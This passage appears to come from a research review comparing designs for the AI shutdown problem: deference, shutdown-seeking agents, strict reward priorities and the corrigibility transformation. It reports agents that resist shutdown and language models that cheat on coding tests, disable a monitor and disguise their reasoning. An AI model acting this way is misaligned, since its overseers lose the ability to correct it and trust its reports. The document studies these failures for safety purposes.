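Benavoli and colleagues also find a problem with forcing people to choose. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better. Someone who can't rank the answers may pick one today and the other tomorrow, which makes her look less reliable than she is. The agent then has less reason to defer to her. They conclude that the agent must allow for gaps in the human's preferences. Under POST, the gaps are in the agent's own preferences.

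#### When the agent's values contain a mistake

Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* shows how a programming error can remove an agent's reason to defer. In his example, an agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 if the person has one set of preferences and −50 if she has another, and the two are equally likely. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error causes the agent to value the −50 outcome at +54.

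A faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the person recommends, since it values that action at either 2 or 54. There is a 5% chance that the agent is faulty and the action is disastrous, which lowers the person's expected result by 2.5. Nothing else in the game is worth more than 2, so no set of instructions gives her a positive expected result. Letting her order a shutdown after the risky action has begun doesn't help, because the faulty agent rates continuing above stopping whichever preferences she has.

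Carey compares this with an agent hard-coded to stop on command. The person can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the agent starts the risky one. A working agent then earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. This requires only one small part of the program to work, while deference requires the agent's whole model of human preferences to be roughly right. But if the agent can avoid the point where people can stop it, the problem returns.

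People most need an off switch when an agent's goals have gone wrong, and Carey's example shows that deference can fail in those cases. The philosopher Sven Neth also disputes the hopeful reading of the off-switch game in *Off-switching not guaranteed*, which Thorstad cites as a challenge.

Thorstad nevertheless defends deference as protection against catastrophe, because an agent can treat an urgent request to stop as a warning. Suppose the agent initially thinks its plan has a 0.1% chance of causing a loss of 1,000 and will otherwise gain 5. The plan's expected value is then about 4. If a warning raises the chance of disaster to 1%, the expected value falls to about −5, and the agent would rather stop. The agent only needs some concern for the harm the person is warning it about, even if it has no dislike of touching buttons.

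This is a good answer for an agent that is wrong about the facts, but it doesn't help with Carey's faulty agent. That agent mistakes a disaster for a success, so a warning that disaster is near gives it no reason to stop. Thorstad would want an argument for expecting errors this bad, so he and Carey disagree mainly about how likely such errors are and how much protection a designer should want against unlikely ones.

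Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, similarly distinguishes agents that are uncertain about their goals from agents that regard them as settled. Uncertain agents can have good reason to defer. For an agent with a settled goal, people's power to override it is just another risk. Clark argues that this is true even if the goal is human welfare, because an agent could weaken human oversight without making people much worse off.

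### Making shutdown the goal

Some researchers drop the ban on causing shutdown. Their agents can satisfy all of Thornley's conditions because they are allowed to try to get the button pressed.

The simplest shutdown-seeking agent is a 2016 design by Jarryd Martin and colleagues, described in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024). The agent receives a negative reward at every step until it shuts down, and zero from then on. If each step is worth −1, running for ten more steps is worth −10. The agent therefore shuts down as soon as it can, which makes it fairly safe but not very useful.

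Conitzer tries to make such an agent useful by putting shutdown out of its reach until it becomes dangerously capable. Its main goal is to shut itself down, and its second is to help people. He imagines two sandboxes, or closed computing environments, one inside the other, with an off switch between them. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any agent capable enough to worry its developers can get out and press the switch. A less capable agent can't get out, so it helps people instead. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson discuss a similar arrangement, and also the possibility of offering an agent access to the switch as a reward for completing tasks.

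One attraction of Conitzer's agent is that nobody has to notice the danger, because the agent has its own reason to reveal how capable it is. Deference works only if people can tell when an agent should stop and are willing to stop it, and they may be tempted to keep using an agent that is making them money.

He sketches a proof that developers who use this design will never create a dangerous AI. For every dangerous level of capability, it assumes that:

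1. Some lower level is already enough to get out of the inner sandbox.
2. Developers test an AI between these two levels before they try anything stronger.
3. That AI immediately gets out and presses the switch.
4. The developers then stop building stronger ones.

The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumptions, which Conitzer admits are strong. He states them to show where the plan could fail. The first requires developers to anticipate every dangerous ability, and the second rules out sudden jumps in capability. The fourth is about how people respond, and it could fail if they keep strengthening the inner sandbox and carrying on.

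The third assumption bears most directly on the old ban on causing shutdown. An agent that seeks shutdown might choose a destructive method, or spend time rearranging the world to make sure it succeeds. Conitzer suggests telling the agent to shut down quickly and with little effect on anything else, and making the approved switch by far the easiest route. But "little effect" is hard to specify precisely, and training may not give the agent exactly the goal developers intended.

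The design could also fail if the agent shuts down too late. People might come to depend on the agent before it manages to reach the switch, and then lose it. Conitzer proposes using barriers that an agent either gets past immediately or never gets past.

### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi keeps the ban on causing shutdown and gives up the idea that one undivided reward should cover everything. The agent instead has five separate rewards, in this order:

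1. Waiting for a person's approval
2. Keeping the off switch working
3. Telling the truth
4. Avoiding irreversible effects
5. Doing the task

The agent still adds these up, but the weights are meant to be far enough apart that a lower item can't outweigh a higher one. Suppose the weights are 60 for truthfulness, 50 for avoiding irreversible effects and 1 for the task, whose reward ranges from −10 to 10. Lying lowers the truthfulness score from 60 to −60, a loss of 120. It could raise the other two scores by at most 50 and 20, a total of 70, so the agent won't lie to improve them.

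Nayebi proves that in a single-decision version of the off-switch game, an agent with suitable weights always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone and tells the truth. If the agent has learned its rewards imperfectly, the chance of failure rises at most in proportion to the size of the errors.

The theorem for longer tasks is much less useful than it looks. It requires certain safety margins to exceed a quantity that grows with the agent's patience. Let *w* be the weight on avoiding irreversible effects, and let γ be the value of a reward at the next step as a fraction of its value now. By Nayebi's definitions, the margin for avoiding irreversible effects is less than *w*. The quantity it must exceed is 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of all the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by its largest reward. That sum is more than 4*w*, because the other three safety weights are all larger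 than *w*. So the theorem needs

*w* > 8*w* × γ/(1 − γ)

which is possible only if γ is below 1/9. An agent this impatient would rather have one coin now than nine at the next step. The limit on the chance of failure also becomes very loose. With γ at 0.1, ten rounds multiply the error term by more than a billion. A better proof may exist, but this one offers little assurance about an agent with enough patience for long tasks.

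Waiting for approval also doesn't guarantee a good result, since a person can approve something harmful. In *Human Control* (2023), Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt count a shutdown problem as solved only if the agent's expected value to people isn't negative. Nayebi meets this standard in the single-decision game by assuming that the person switches the agent off whenever acting looks worse than stopping, and that shutting down immediately does no harm. Somebody must therefore watch the agent closely, and an agent that has to wait for approval at every step of a 500-step task will interrupt that person 500 times.

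Another of Nayebi's theorems concerns agents that an attacker has altered. It shows that no computer program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate these requirements. Developers can feasibly check a limited number of steps, but they would have to keep repeating those checks and couldn't certify an arbitrary agent as safe forever.

Another limitation of finite weights is that they can deter an agent from a guaranteed violation but not from a small risk of one. In the example above, a 10% chance of losing 120 counts as a loss of 12, which the task reward could outweigh. Benavoli and colleagues avoid this by giving shutdown commands infinitely more value than the task. But such an agent would give up any amount of useful work to make disobedience even slightly less likely. Lexical views in population ethics have a similar implication about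 tiny risks to higher goods. Designers may find this implication easier to accept for an off switch, as long as ordinary work rarely affects the risk of disobedience.

### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Rubi Hudson tries to avoid these performance losses altogether by turning almost any goal into a version that gives the agent no reason to resist shutdown or changes to its goal.

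Hudson's main example is an agent whose goal is to reach a target, but which must cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown request. It could first take a detour to disable such requests. Suppose the target is worth 10, the detour subtracts 1 from the agent's payoff, and the chance of a request is 50%.

| Plan | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse any request | 10 | 10 |
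| Go directly, accept any request | 5 | 10.1 |
| Make the detour, refuse any request | 9 | 9 |
| Make the detour, accept any request | 9 | 9.1 |

To apply the transformation, the designer first gives the agent a way to refuse requests without penalty, so that it has no reason to make the detour. The designer then gives the agent the reward it would expect if it refused, whether or not it refuses, and adds a small bonus for accepting, here 0.1. The agent's best plan is now to go directly to the target and accept any request on the way.

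Hudson's design requires an agent that cares only about the reward for its current action. Such an impatient agent would normally be useless, but here the reward is a forecast of how well the original goal would be achieved in the long run. The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses, before the action has had any effect. The design therefore gives up the assumption that an agent judges actions by their actual consequences.

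Hudson proves that the new goal doesn't reduce performance before a request arrives, provided that an action's results don't depend on which goal the agent has. No other goal that makes an agent equally willing to accept changes would perform better by the original goal's standard. An extended version penalises an agent for creating other agents that resist changes, but it assumes that designers know which actions would create such agents.

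In a small gridworld based on the same example, agents trained on the transformed goal usually behaved as intended, while agents trained in four other ways almost never did. In a second gridworld, giving agents a large reward for accepting changes worked nearly as well as transforming the goal.

Hudson also tested three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The models were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found an intention to cheat. The table shows averages across the three models.

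| | Told to pass the tests | Also told they could disable the monitor | Given the transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0.0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The models kept cheating but almost stopped trying to avoid being caught. The transformation should have this effect, since it leaves the original goal unchanged and relies on people to correct it. However, the models received the new goal as an instruction, without training on it. Like Rajamanoharan and Nanda's result, this one is therefore evidence that current models mostly accept shutdown when told clearly enough that they should. It is weaker evidence that training would give a more capable agent the transformed goal.

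The design also depends on refusal having a smaller drawback for the agent than any other way of avoiding a request. If another method has no drawback, the agent has no reason not to use it, so Hudson wants developers to make sure that disrupting requests always has at least a small one. Thornley's ReSIC assumption is very similar. Both designs can also fail if an agent prevents shutdown by accident.

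### Choosing between these designs and POST

The designs give up different things, and each has its own way of going wrong.

| Design | What the designer gives up | What could make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| POST | Complete preferences | Resisting costs the agent nothing |
| Trained aversion | Indifference to button manipulation | The aversion is too narrow or too weak |
| Deference | A goal the agent treats as settled | The agent badly misunderstands what people want |
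| Seeking shutdown | The ban on causing shutdown | A harmful route to shutdown is easier than the switch |
| Strict priorities | A single undivided reward | The agent measures the priorities badly, or nobody supervises it |
| Corrigibility transformation | Judging actions by their actual consequences | Blocking requests is as cheap as refusing them |

Researchers could compare some of these approaches by training the same model in several ways, giving every version the same tasks and counting how much work each completes when nobody interrupts it. Tests like those of Biyani and colleagues could then measure how often each version stops for its operator and how often an impostor can stop it. Existing results can't be compared this way because Cullen and colleagues scored their POST agents on usefulness and neutrality, while Hudson recorded how often agents did what the designer intended, and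 the two studies used different gridworlds and models.

An agent with the transformed goal should do better than a POST agent on uninterrupted work if Hudson's assumptions hold. Unlike a neutral agent, it would ask its user for another hour whenever the extra time was worth the trouble. Nayebi's agent would probably do worst on long tasks, because it has to keep waiting for approval. Experiments could test these predictions.

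The proposals are harder to rank on safety, because the order changes with the kind of failure. If an agent has badly mistaken goals, like the paperclip maker, POST and the transformation should still work, while deference may fail as it does in Carey's example. If an agent can resist shutdown without giving anything up, neither POST nor the transformation gives it a reason to hold back, and even a patchy aversion would help. If nobody notices that an agent has become dangerous, nobody will try to switch it off, so POST won't help and only an agent that seeks shutdown is likely to stop.

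A test can show how well a design copes with each of these failures. Combining the results requires estimating how likely each failure is and judging how bad it would be. There is little evidence for estimating those likelihoods in agents much more capable than today's. A company worried about impostors halting its systems might also reasonably rank the designs differently from one worried about a single agent that can't be stopped.

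Designers can avoid part of the choice by combining methods. Thornley regards POST as a backup for a trained aversion, and Conitzer intends the goal of shutting down as an addition to other safety measures. But these two backups are incompatible, because an agent that wants to shut down prefers short trajectories to long ones, and an agent that satisfies POST has no such preference. A designer therefore can't combine them to get both protection against dangers that nobody notices and an agent that never tries to bring about its own shutdown.
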